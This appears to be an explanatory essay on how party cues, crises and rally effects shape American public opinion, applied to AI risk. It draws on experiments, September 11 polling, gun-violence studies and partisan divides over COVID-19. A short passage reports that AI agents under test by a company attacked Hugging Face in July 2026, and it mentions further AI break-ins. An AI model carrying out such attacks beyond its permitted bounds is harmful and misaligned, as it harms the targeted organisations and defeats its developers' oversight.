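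The assumption that party leaders take opposing positions was weak for AI until recently. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Republican congressional leaders twice failed to pass a measure blocking state AI laws. Trump then ordered officials to propose a lighter national framework to Congress. Much of the president's party disagreed with him, so Republican voters heard no single party line.

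Democratic leaders also have reasons to make AI a party issue. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes Democratic candidates who campaigned on making companies pay more for the energy their data centers use and discovered a broader hostility to AI among voters. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, says that the pollster Blue Rose Research was looking for the AI rhetoric that most effectively "increases support for Democrats". ITIF opposes that message, so its account is hostile, but parties routinely test messages this way.

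The political scientist Kyle Saunders suggests in *AIPolitics 18* that even if leaders and voters both divide, voters may not have followed their leaders. On one view of how American parties changed after the 1970s, politicians made their differences clear and voters who already leaned left or right moved to the party that suited them. A similar process on AI could begin with voters. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that people's beliefs about AI's economic winners and losers already match their political preferences. Pew's data also show Democratic concern rising and Republican concern falling well before Trump's hoax posts. To show that a party cue changes minds, researchers have to assign it at random.

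### The same science under two presidents

Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, studied a policy for which they could truthfully attribute the supporting case to either the Trump or the Biden administration. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved spraying citrus trees with streptomycin, an antibiotic that doctors also use to treat people. The spray reduces the damage from citrus greening, an incurable disease that has devastated Florida's orange groves. Opponents sued, and under President Joe Biden the EPA defended the decision in court using the same scientific evidence.

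The study recruited 5,566 Democrats online in spring 2024 and told all of them about the disease and the spraying. One group, a fifth of the participants, read no arguments about safety. The other two groups read the objections, including that the European Union and Brazil don't allow the practice and that it might encourage antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Both groups then read the same five statements from EPA scientists saying that the risks were small. The text and photo attributed this position to Biden's EPA for one group and to Trump's EPA for the other.

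| What the researchers measured | Biden's EPA | Trump's EPA | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted spraying to remain legal | 28.6% | 21.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of a $1 bonus given to a group opposing spraying | 34.3% | 39.4% | 34.8% |
| Price they would pay for an $8 orange juice gift card | $1.61 | $1.69 | $1.64 |

Attributing the science to Trump's EPA reduced support for spraying by 7.5 points, or about a quarter, compared with the Biden group. Trust in the evaluation, measured by an index of several questions, fell by 0.37 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Replacing the EPA's name with "the relevant regulatory agency" made no difference, which suggests that people were reacting to the president.

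The party label had a smaller effect than the arguments. Support was 18 points lower among Democrats who read both the objections and the defence from Biden's EPA than among those who read neither. The agency's reassurance did not cancel the effect of the objections, even under a president they liked.

A few days later, the researchers contacted participants again, in what looked like an unrelated survey about groceries, and offered them the orange juice gift card. The differences in what they would pay were not statistically significant, so people who gave more money to oppose the spraying were apparently no less willing to drink the juice. Similarly, voters may express distrust of a president when they answer a pollster's question about AI, without that distrust affecting how they use AI or judge a specific safety measure.

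It is unclear whether the Democrats were protecting their standing with other Democrats. Those who read about Trump's EPA guessed that 34% of Democrats supported spraying, while those who read about Biden's guessed 52%, so the label changed their view of what other Democrats thought. But they may also have reasoned that officials under Trump were more likely to distort the evidence. The researchers could not recruit enough Republicans to include them in the experiment.

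Distrust of the other party's administration could already be affecting opinion on AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in Pew's June 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, although the parties were equally concerned about AI in daily life. More than half of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate it effectively, compared with about a third of Republicans. If a federal agency declared an AI system safe under Trump, Democrats might therefore worry more than they would under a Democratic president. Such distrust may explain some of the 10-point rise in Democratic concern between 2024 and 2026, though rising fears about jobs are another plausible cause.

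### Which cues have the most effect

A cue against a policy can affect opinion more than a cue for it. Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, described a hypothetical trade agreement between the United States and Britain to 964 people. Support fell by 22 points among those told that their own party's members of Congress opposed the deal, by 10 points among those told that the other party supported it, and by 15 points among those told that both parties opposed it. Learning that their own party supported the deal made no significant difference.

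Part of the reason may be that about 80% of participants supported the agreement anyway, leaving little room for an increase. But Ma and Miles found the same asymmetry in people's beliefs about the deal's benefits, which had more room to rise. They suggest that a warning from one's own party makes people anxious about whether they will be among the losers. People who received such a warning were also more likely to click on further information, which would be surprising if people used party cues only to avoid thinking. In a second experiment, cues again lowered support for a trade deal but had no significant effect on views of a tax cut or of looser rules on employing teenagers. Both samples came from a volunteer panel, which may not represent the country.

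AI safety laws, like the trade deal, are complicated and popular. A poll for an advocacy group, summarized in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for AI. If the trade results carry over, endorsements from party leaders would add little to that support, while opposition from one party's leaders could reduce it considerably among that party's voters.

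Solar geoengineering, a set of proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is closer in subject to AI because it is also unfamiliar, technical and potentially dangerous on a global scale. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment that varied who delivered the information. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a Republican messenger about 1.0 points more than a Democratic one, and Democrats trusted a Democratic messenger about 1.3 points more than a Republican one. The messenger's party had a much smaller effect on support for the technology, about 0.4 points among both Republicans and Democrats. When each group heard from the other party's messenger, Democrats still supported the technology about 2 points more than Republicans did. Most of the gap between the parties therefore did not depend on who was speaking.

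### Whether a leader's position closes people's minds

Both accounts raise the worry that people stop listening to arguments once their leader has taken a position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues became less persuasive when people knew that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position influenced people's attitudes but did not make them ignore or discount the arguments, as Rand explained to MIT Sloan (2023). Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under several further checks.

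According to an account of the study by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, people treated the cue and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combined them. This supports a less gloomy explanation of why partisans disagree, in which they are updating their beliefs in the ordinary way but trust different sources. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how this works:

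odds after = odds before × strength of the cue × strength of the argument.

The strength of a piece of evidence is how much more likely it would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Republican and a Democrat both think there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that advanced AI seriously endangers humanity. Trump then calls the danger a hoax. The Republican trusts him and thinks he would be only a quarter as likely to say this if the danger were real, so the Republican's odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%. The Democrat thinks Trump would say it either way and stays at 50%. They are now 30 points apart, though neither has reasoned badly.

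Both then read a report about an AI break-in that they consider three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The Republican's estimate of the danger rises from 20% to 43% and the Democrat's from 50% to 75%, so the gap between them is about as wide as before. Two more independent reports of equal strength would bring the Republican to 87% and the Democrat to 96%, and enough evidence would eventually outweigh the party cue.

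Identity-protective cognition instead predicts that, in an extreme case, the Republican would find reasons to dismiss every report and stay at 20%, so each new incident would widen the gap. After an AI incident, it is therefore more informative to check whether worry rises in both parties than to measure the gap between them.

The findings of Tappin and colleagues support ordinary updating, but their experiment presented leaders' positions without the supporting arguments that partisan media usually provide. Participants also reacted to isolated statements, with no neighbours or relatives watching them change their minds. The results seem to conflict with those of Druckman and colleagues, who found that party polarization reduced the influence of arguments. One difference is that Druckman and colleagues stressed how far apart the parties were, which may have made loyalty feel more important.

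People who update on evidence in the ordinary way may still disagree, because they also judge who is making an argument. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are politically biased. If Republicans came to see AI researchers as allies of the Democrats, a careful report on a break-in would persuade them less, even if they read it with an open mind.

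### When voters refuse to follow

Leaders can move their supporters, but not on every issue. For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal version of a policy and others that he supported a conservative version. Many Republicans moved toward whichever version they were told he favoured, especially those who knew little about politics. But in a later experiment of the same design, Republicans were less likely to follow Trump toward a liberal position on issues that mattered to them personally.

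Party leaders can sometimes shift even strongly held opinions. Republicans had become especially supportive of free speech in recent years, yet Trump's rhetoric against it increased support for censorship among his voters, according to the headline finding of another PsyPost report. But in an Oxford master's thesis on regulating online speech, Joshua Berry found that hypothetical tweets from politicians on people's own side did not consistently shift their already polarized views.

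AI falls between a new issue and a settled one. Many voters are worried about it, but fewer seem to have an opinion on how to regulate it, and few probably consider it as important as their income or religion. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and concluded that Trump voters in Republican states oppose accelerationism, the policy of developing AI as fast as possible. But the survey cannot show whether they would still disagree with Trump if he campaigned on the issue for a year.

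### Experiments on AI itself

Experiments on opinions about AI have mostly varied the message, not the party behind it. Battiston and colleagues gave people an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, without naming a party. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People moved most when the statement contradicted their earlier beliefs, so their views became less polarized. This fits the idea that people are open to arguments, at least before a party has adopted them. However, the statements were about jobs, and people may respond differently to warnings about catastrophe.

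Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how positive and negative accounts of AI's environmental effects changed opinion in a sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive account made people more optimistic about those effects, reduced support for regulation and increased support for government subsidies to help people adopt AI. The study compared messages, not parties, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a senator made the same case.

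The evidence on parties is mostly correlational. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Green Party supporters in Germany were the most likely to support moderating what AI systems produce. The paper attributes this to voters following their parties' signals, but people who already favour moderation could also be drawn to those parties.

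Mitts and Raviv's *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (2024) describes a design better suited to the question, which randomly varies both the content and the source of a message about AI. A newer experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* and scheduled to run from August 21 to November 1, 2026, comes closer to testing Kahan's explanation. Participants reflect on different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. If their choices depend on which part they reflected on, that would suggest that group loyalties shape which of AI's consequences people care about, but not that those concerns came from party leaders.

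Surveys give a rough idea of how much difference a leader's name could make. In a poll for an advocacy group, 72% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted mandatory safety tests before AI systems are released, and the parties were within 5 points on an off switch and on having Congress address loss of control. None of these questions mentioned a politician. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey. The question has people choose between the parties, so a wide gap is unsurprising, but any real AI law will also be associated with a president.

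## Unity after a shock and how long it lasts

Voters tend to divide over a danger when their leaders take opposing positions on it. A shock can unite them for a time if leaders of both parties respond in the same way. Political scientists call this short-lived rise in national agreement and support for leaders a rally effect, and they usually measure it by the president's approval rating in polls.

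The political scientist John Mueller introduced the idea of a rally effect in 1970. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) quotes his 1973 definition, which requires an event to be international, to directly involve the United States and particularly the president, and to be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". His examples ranged from military interventions to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. He found that bad news raised a president's approval about as readily as good news did.

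Most rallies in presidential approval are modest. *Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect* (Moore, 2001) lists the jumps of 10 points or more that Gallup recorded from 1941. Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose by 12 points after Pearl Harbor and John F. Kennedy's by 13 after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and each rally lasted about 30 weeks. Jimmy Carter gained 13 points when Iranians took American hostages in 1979, but he lost the gain within 16 weeks.

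### Patriotism or silence

One explanation for the unity after a shock is patriotism. The American president is both a party politician and head of state, so in a crisis people rally to the president as a symbol of the country.

Brody (1991), in *Assessing the President*, proposed a different cause of rallies. In a crisis, politicians from the other party often say nothing critical, because they lack information or don't want to look disloyal, so journalists have no criticism to report and the public hears only that the president is doing well. Brody pointed out that Gerald Ford's approval rose when Cambodian forces seized the *Mayaguez* in 1975, but Lyndon Johnson's did not when North Korea seized the *Pueblo* in 1968. If patriotism alone caused rallies, both presidents should have gained approval.

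Hetherington and Nelson answer that Ford sent in the Marines while Johnson left the *Pueblo* in captivity, so only Ford gave patriots something to cheer. They also suspect that Brody has reversed cause and effect, and that opponents stay quiet because the public has already rallied. The day after the hostages were taken in Iran, the Republican presidential candidate John Connally criticized Carter. The public reacted so badly that Connally reversed himself and called on the country to support the president.

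The two explanations make different predictions about how a rally ends. If approval rose because people heard only one side, it should fall once opponents resume their criticism. The fall should be steepest among the opponents' supporters, who trust the critics, and slight among the president's party. If approval rose because of patriotic feeling, it should fade as the crisis recedes, whatever the opposition does. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism better explains why rallies start, and that the behaviour of opposition leaders helps explain how long rallies last.

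### George W. Bush after 11 September 2001

The largest rally in presidential approval in Gallup's records followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Gallup (2002) reported that 51% of Americans approved of President George W. Bush on September 7–10, 86% on September 14–15, and 90% on September 21–22, the highest approval it had ever recorded for a president.

Bush had gained 39 points, so he would have lost half the gain when his rating reached

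51 + 39/2 = 70.5%.

Bush's approval rating first dropped below that level on June 3–6, 2002, at 70%, about eight and a half months after the peak. It then recovered to 76% before falling to 69% in late July, so a more cautious estimate is ten months. This decline was slow by historical standards. According to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002), Bush stayed within five points of his peak for 16 weeks, while earlier presidents had typically done so for one to four weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Falls to Pre-9/11 Approval Rating* reported that his rating took about two years to return to its pre-attack level. That period also included the invasion of Iraq.

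The partisan gap reopened sooner. The table combines figures from Hetherington and Nelson with Gallup's polls from 2002.

| Gallup poll | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | 89% | 53% | 28% | 61 |
| September 21–22, 2001 | 98% | 91% | 84% | 14 |
| Late May 2002 | 97% | 75% | 59% | 38 |
| June 3–6, 2002 | 96% | 68% | 49% | 47 |
| July 22–24, 2002 | 96% | 66% | 49% | 47 |
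| Early October 2002 | 95% | not given | 45% | 50 |

The September 11 attacks narrowed the partisan gap in approval of Bush by 47 points, but it widened again by 33 points within nine months. Almost all of the change came from Democrats, because nearly all Republicans approved of Bush throughout. Democratic approval rose 56 points after the attacks, then fell back most of the way.

The drop in early June fits Brody's account well. It followed a week of heavy news coverage of what the administration had known before the attacks, and Moore (2002), in *Bush Approval Drops to Post-9/11 Low*, found that Democrats and independents had turned against Bush while Republicans had not. But Democratic approval had already dropped from the mid-80s to the low or middle 60s by early April, according to Gallup's *Bush's Job Approval Rating at 76%* (2002). Democratic leaders still supported the war on terrorism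 then and criticized Bush mainly on energy, corporate scandals and the economy. Criticism on other subjects may therefore have been enough to weaken the rally, or patriotic feeling may have been fading on its own. Because the decline was steady, at about six points every three months, it is hard to tell which.

Trust in the government may have fallen partly because people went back to judging it by its ordinary work. Before the September 11 attacks, 30% of Americans said they trusted the federal government at least most of the time. Two weeks afterwards 64% did, and by July 2002 the figure was close to its old level. In a January 2002 ABC News poll, 69% of people asked about national security and terrorism said they trusted the government, compared with 38% of people asked about matters such as health care and the economy. Hetherington and Nelson infer that trust rose because people were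 thinking about the crisis, and fell when they stopped.

People who followed politics closely rallied less. The political scientist Jonathan Ladd analysed interviews with the same people in 2000 and 2002 and found that Bush gained support among less politically aware people whatever they thought about defence policy. More aware people changed their view of him less, and according to The Monkey Cage (2008), a political science blog, the change depended heavily on whether they already agreed with him on defence. This fits Zaller's argument that attentive people screen new messages against what they already believe.

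### Agreeing that a danger is real

Supporting a leader is different from agreeing that a danger is real, although in September 2001 most Americans did both. People can approve of a president who plays down a threat, or take a threat seriously and blame the president for it. Personal fear also varied widely while Bush's approval was at its height. *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (Newman and Hartman, 2017) cites figures from the weeks after the attacks, when about 75% of New Yorkers worried that they or a family member would be a victim of a future attack, compared with 31% of all Americans.

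A shocking event may not produce agreement even among the people closest to it. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting one of the largest oil spills in history. In his dissertation *Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion* (2013), Bradford Bishop used a survey that interviewed the same people up to 12 times between 2008 and 2010. People in counties that depended heavily on offshore drilling were more likely than others to favour it after the spill, but not before. Bishop found no significant evidence that living in a county damaged by the oil changed people's views.

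Bishop argues that few people thought much about drilling until the disaster made it a national issue. Once they did, residents of oil counties could see that they might lose their livelihoods under new restrictions. The split was economic rather than partisan, but such a split could easily become partisan if the affected places mostly voted for one party. An AI accident could similarly alert people in towns built around data centers to what they would lose under a strict law. Still, disasters can shift national opinion. In a separate analysis covering 1974 to 2011, Bishop found that major environmental disasters played an important role in public demand for environmental protection.

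Researchers using the same survey have reached opposite conclusions about the effect of mass shootings. Newman and Hartman compared where about 55,000 Americans interviewed in 2010 lived with the locations of 125 shootings. People who lived nearer to a shooting were more likely to support stricter gun laws, especially if it was recent or had many victims. The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that a nearby shooting moves supporters of both parties in the same direction.

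David Barney and Brian Schaffner (2019) reanalysed the part of the study that interviewed the same people more than once. They found that living near a new shooting had, on average, no detectable effect on support for gun control, because Democrats became more supportive and Republicans less, and the two shifts cancelled out, as in the Kyoto debate of 1997. Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don’t Lead to Gun Control* (2019) presents this as a source of the political deadlock on guns.

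In their reply, *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data*, Newman and Hartman (2019) acknowledged an error in their original data processing but defended their conclusion. Of the 2,592 people whom Barney and Schaffner had counted as exposed to a new shooting, 70% had already lived near another in the previous ten years. These people might have changed their minds long before the survey began. When Newman and Hartman excluded everyone exposed in the previous five years, newly exposed people had 27% higher odds of supporting stricter laws in one model and 41% higher odds in another.

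The reply doesn't settle the dispute. In the model that gave 27%, excluding everyone exposed in the previous ten years reduced the estimate to 5%, which was not statistically significant. If earlier shootings had been hiding it, excluding more of the people who lived near them should have made the effect clearer, although it also left fewer people to study. The reply also focuses on the average effect, so it leaves open whether Democrats and Republicans moved apart.

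Both sides studied people who lived near a shooting, but everyone else learns about one from the news, along with competing explanations of what went wrong. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, gun control groups called for tighter laws, while the National Rifle Association argued for more armed guards. Almost everyone agreed that the killings were horrifying, but people disagreed about the remedy. National support for gun control rose after the shootings at Columbine and Sandy Hook and then fell back quickly.

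Countries can act on a moment of agreement if they move fast. Britain banned private handguns after the 1996 Dunblane massacre, and Australia outlawed automatic and semi-automatic weapons after the Port Arthur massacre the same year.

### Whether an AI incident could start a rally

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met few of Mueller's conditions. The attackers were AI agents that an American company was testing, and the president was not directly involved. The public learned the details gradually, over about six weeks.

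The lack of an outside enemy may matter most. People could in principle unite against rogue AI agents, but those agents come from American companies whose products many Americans use, and the industry has political allies and opponents at home. An AI attack by another country would be closer to Pearl Harbor or September 11. Americans might then rally behind the president, but their anger would probably focus on the attacker rather than on AI. They might become less willing to slow AI development, even while agreeing that AI is dangerous. They might also want the United States to build more powerful AI faster, much as Sputnik led it to expand its space programme.

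How long a rally lasts seems to depend more on whether people think the leader is succeeding than on whether the crisis has a clear end. The Gulf War of 1991 ended in a quick victory that took the elder George Bush to 89% approval, yet ten months later he was below 50%. The war on terrorism had no obvious end, and its rally lasted far longer. Carter's hostage crisis was also open-ended, but his approval collapsed as his efforts to free the hostages failed. Success would be hard to show after an AI incident, because a company can shut down the agents that caused it, but other companies will still be running similar systems. Each new break-in would raise doubts about the response to the last one.

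If Newman and Hartman are right that the first nearby mass shooting changes more minds than later ones, people who already became worried about AI in July may not become much more worried after a similar break-in. A later incident would have to be much worse, or reach people who had ignored the earlier ones, to change opinion as much.

A rally also needs a leader who takes up the cause. Bush declared a war on terrorism within days. Trump called fears about AI a hoax, much as he had at times played down COVID-19 in early 2020. If patriotic feeling increased his approval after an AI disaster, more people might believe him that the danger was exaggerated. Brody's condition was also not met in September 2026, because Democratic politicians were calling for regulation and some prominent Republicans were disagreeing with Trump in public.

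People can agree about a danger without rallying behind anyone. After Trump's posts, most people in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control. A president who dismisses a risk may even strengthen that demand among people who distrust him. Bishop found that Americans wanted more environmental protection when a Republican was in the White House, and that the president's party mattered more than the policies the government adopted. But people already had firm expectations of each party on the environment, and they may not yet have them on AI.

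Trump could also change his mind after a much worse incident. His voters would probably accept the change, since they were almost evenly divided over pausing AI development even when he opposed it. Democrats would be harder to unite behind him. News coverage of what Bush's administration had known came almost nine months after the September 11 attacks, but journalists and Democratic politicians could quote Trump's hoax posts on the day of an AI disaster.

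## COVID-19: how a shared shock divided the American public

September 11 briefly united Americans behind their president. COVID-19 killed far more people and disrupted daily life in every state, yet Donald Trump's approval rose by only about five points in March 2020 before falling back. By then Democrats and Republicans already differed in how much they worried about the virus and what they were doing to avoid it.

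### From the first case to the first lockdowns

The United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case in the third week of January 2020. On January 22, Trump said that the country had the virus "totally under control", and on January 31 he restricted travel from China. Some leading Democrats also reassured the public. On February 24 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, toured San Francisco's Chinatown to encourage people to visit it, and in early March Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, was still urging New Yorkers to go out.

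The parties in Congress nevertheless talked about the virus differently. Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) found in *Elusive consensus* that a computer model could correctly identify a member's party from the text and timing of a tweet about COVID-19 76% of the time. Democrats wrote more about public health and workers, and Republicans more about China and businesses. The model could most easily tell the parties apart in mid-February, weeks before most Americans changed their daily lives.

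On February 28, Trump told a rally in South Carolina that Democrats were politicizing the virus and that this was "their new hoax". He later said he meant their criticism of him, not the disease. About a week later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that roughly two-thirds of Democrats and one-third of Republicans were concerned that they or someone they knew would catch the virus.

For a short time in mid-March, the two parties' leaders gave similar advice. Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, and three days later the White House asked people to avoid gatherings of more than ten. Governors of both parties were closing schools. For *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages*, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) surveyed 3,000 adults from March 20 to 23 and later re-interviewed the panel. The table shows what people reported doing in response to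 the virus in the first round, with party gaps adjusted for age, sex, race, marital status, income, education, state and how urban their county was.

| Reported behaviour | All adults | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for information on COVID-19 | 55% | 19 |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17 |
| Self-quarantined | 36% | 12 |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 12 |
| Washed hands more often | 85% | 9 |
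| Bought hand sanitizer | 41% | 8 |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6 |
| Visited a doctor | 5% | No significant gap |

Overall, 77% of adults avoided gatherings, so a large majority of Republicans did so despite a partisan gap of 12 points. Party still predicted behaviour better than education or income did. The one clear exception was travel, where families earning $150,000 were 15 points more likely to have changed their plans than families earning $50,000. For each of their 38 questions, Gadarian and colleagues also ran a statistical procedure that discards weak predictors. Being a Democrat remained as a predictor for 31 questions, and having only a high school education, the next most useful predictor, remained for 17.

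Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support restricting international travel and delaying elections until the threat had passed. Democrats were more likely to support paid sick leave and cancelling public events. The parties did not differ on restricting domestic travel. Much of the disagreement over policy followed the parties' existing positions on borders and public spending.

### From April to the summer

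In surveys, loyal Democrats might overstate how cautious they were, and loyal Republicans might understate it. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Polarization and public health* by using phone-location data. They found that people in more Republican areas reduced their movements less, even after accounting for population density, local cases and local rules. Phone data describe places, though, and the people staying at home in a Republican county may be its Democrats. The researchers therefore also surveyed individuals and found party gaps in distancing and in beliefs about the risk.

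Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues used data from 15 million smartphones and found that counties that voted for Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less between March and May than counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. The difference grew over time, and infections and deaths later rose faster in the pro-Trump counties. Johns Hopkins' *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, a review of the study, advises caution because partisanship and distancing are hard to measure this way.

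National leaders' messages diverged again within days of the White House guidelines. Trump warned on March 22 that the cure must not be worse than the problem, and said on March 24 that he hoped to reopen the country by Easter. On April 3, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, reversed its earlier advice and recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. Trump announced the change and said he would not wear one. Two weeks later, as protesters demanded an end to lockdowns, he called on his followers to "liberate" Minnesota, Michigan and Virginia, all states with Democratic governors.

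The party gaps widened over these months. *Partisan polarization and resistance to elite messages* reports two surveys of about 2,000 Pennsylvanians each, which found larger party differences over coronavirus policies in May and June than in April. *Partisan Pandemic* (2020) draws on 1.1 million responses collected daily from April 4 to September 10. It found that partisanship explained willingness to stay at home better than health concerns did, and that the effect of partisanship grew over time, especially among Republicans.

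By May, Democrats and Republicans were nearly 60 points apart on some questions. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* cites a poll in which 97% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were significantly worried about the virus, and another in which 92% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately. These gaps are several times larger than any in the March table, but the questions differ too much to measure how much the partisan gap grew. People can also disagree sharply about reopening while behaving in fairly similar ways.

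The partisan gap in mask wearing narrowed even as the argument over masks continued. Pew Research Center found in early June that 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wore a mask in shops all or most of the time. By August the figures were 92% and 76%, and the gap had fallen from 23 points to 16. Many states and large retailers had begun to require masks in the meantime. When a rule applies to every customer, party cues have less effect on behaviour.

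*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021 and found that Republicans and Democrats did not converge, even among people at high risk of dying if they caught the virus. These people had the strongest personal reason to judge the danger correctly, so if party loyalty affected only what people told pollsters, it should have mattered least to them.

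### Vaccines and deaths

Vaccines became available to all American adults in spring 2021, after Trump left office. In May, 57.1% of Republicans and 74.0% of Democrats reported being vaccinated, according to *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics*. Republicans also averaged more daily contacts over the first 13 months of the pandemic, 6.6 compared with 5.3 for Democrats.

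Differences like these should eventually affect death rates. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* divides the year from February 2020 into three periods. In the first three months, the virus mainly struck Democratic-leaning urban counties with many international connections. From May to September, Republican counties with large Hispanic and Black populations fared worst. From October to February, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, after the researchers controlled for several kinds of social disadvantage.

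County figures don't show how the people who died had voted. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz came closer in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), which linked about 538,000 deaths to voter registration records. They calculated excess deaths, the number above what pre-pandemic patterns would predict for people of the same age, county and party. Through April 2021, Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates. From May 2021, when every adult could get a vaccine, the Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points (43%) higher than the Democratic rate.

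The timing suggests that differences in vaccination contributed to the gap, which was larger in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated. But the records did not include each person's vaccination status, and most of the gap came from Ohio. Other influences on health may also have contributed. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that political ideology was already becoming a better predictor of Americans' health during the 2010s, though its link with mortality became consistently significant only after 2020.

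### Canada, where the parties agreed

Canada faced the same virus at about the same time, and Canadians followed much of the same American news. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, collected 33,142 tweets posted by members of the federal Parliament since January 1 and read the 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. No member suggested that the danger was exaggerated. Members of all three main parties stressed distancing and hygiene in roughly equal proportions.

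The Canadian public also divided little along party lines. People in Conservative-voting municipalities searched for "coronavirus" as often as people elsewhere, after adjustment for income, education and population. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians from April 2 to 6, supporters of the Liberals, Conservatives and New Democrats did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the pandemic was or in how much they practiced social distancing. Perceived severity did differ by ideology, with the most consistently left-wing people scoring 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the most consistently right-wing scoring 0.71.

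That gap suggests that people on the right may take a pandemic somewhat less seriously even if their leaders urge them to be careful. Some of the American gap probably has the same cause. But Merkley and colleagues describe the partisan differences in Canada as very small even before accounting for ideology, whereas the American ones were large and growing.

A comparison of two countries cannot prove that agreement among leaders caused the difference. Canadian politicians may have agreed partly because their voters already did, and Canada also had universal health insurance and less bitter party politics. The study covers only the first weeks, and the Canadian consensus weakened as the burdens of the pandemic grew. In early 2022, truck drivers occupied central Ottawa to protest against vaccine rules, and some Conservative politicians supported them.

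In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed the danger of the virus, and Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found higher peaks of excess deaths in municipalities where he had won more votes. Italy fits this pattern less well because its government imposed a strict national lockdown. Even so, Barbieri and Bonini (2021), in *Political orientation and adherence to social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found less distancing in provinces that leaned toward the extreme right and in those with many protest votes. Some people may have disregarded the rules because they distrusted the government, without any leader telling them the virus was harmless.

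### The same policy from politicians or experts

Comparisons between countries cannot separate a leader's influence from other national differences. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment conducted in August 2020 with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Each person read either a plan that prioritized public health, with strict rules and an 18-month lockdown, or one that prioritized economic recovery, with looser rules for six months. The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts such as the World Health Organization. People then rated their support from −3 to +3.

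Liberals' average support for a plan was 1.05 when liberal politicians proposed it and 0.66 when conservative politicians did. Conservatives' average support was 0.93 when their own side proposed the plan and 0.66 when the other side did. These are small shifts on a seven-point scale. The content of the plan mattered more, since people rated the public health plan 1.26 on average and the economic one 0.49.

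Plans from experts (0.99) and coalitions (0.93) did about as well as plans from a person's own side (1.00), and all three beat plans from the opposing side (0.66). Since experts did no better than a person's own side, the benefit of a neutral source seems to come from removing a disliked politician's name.

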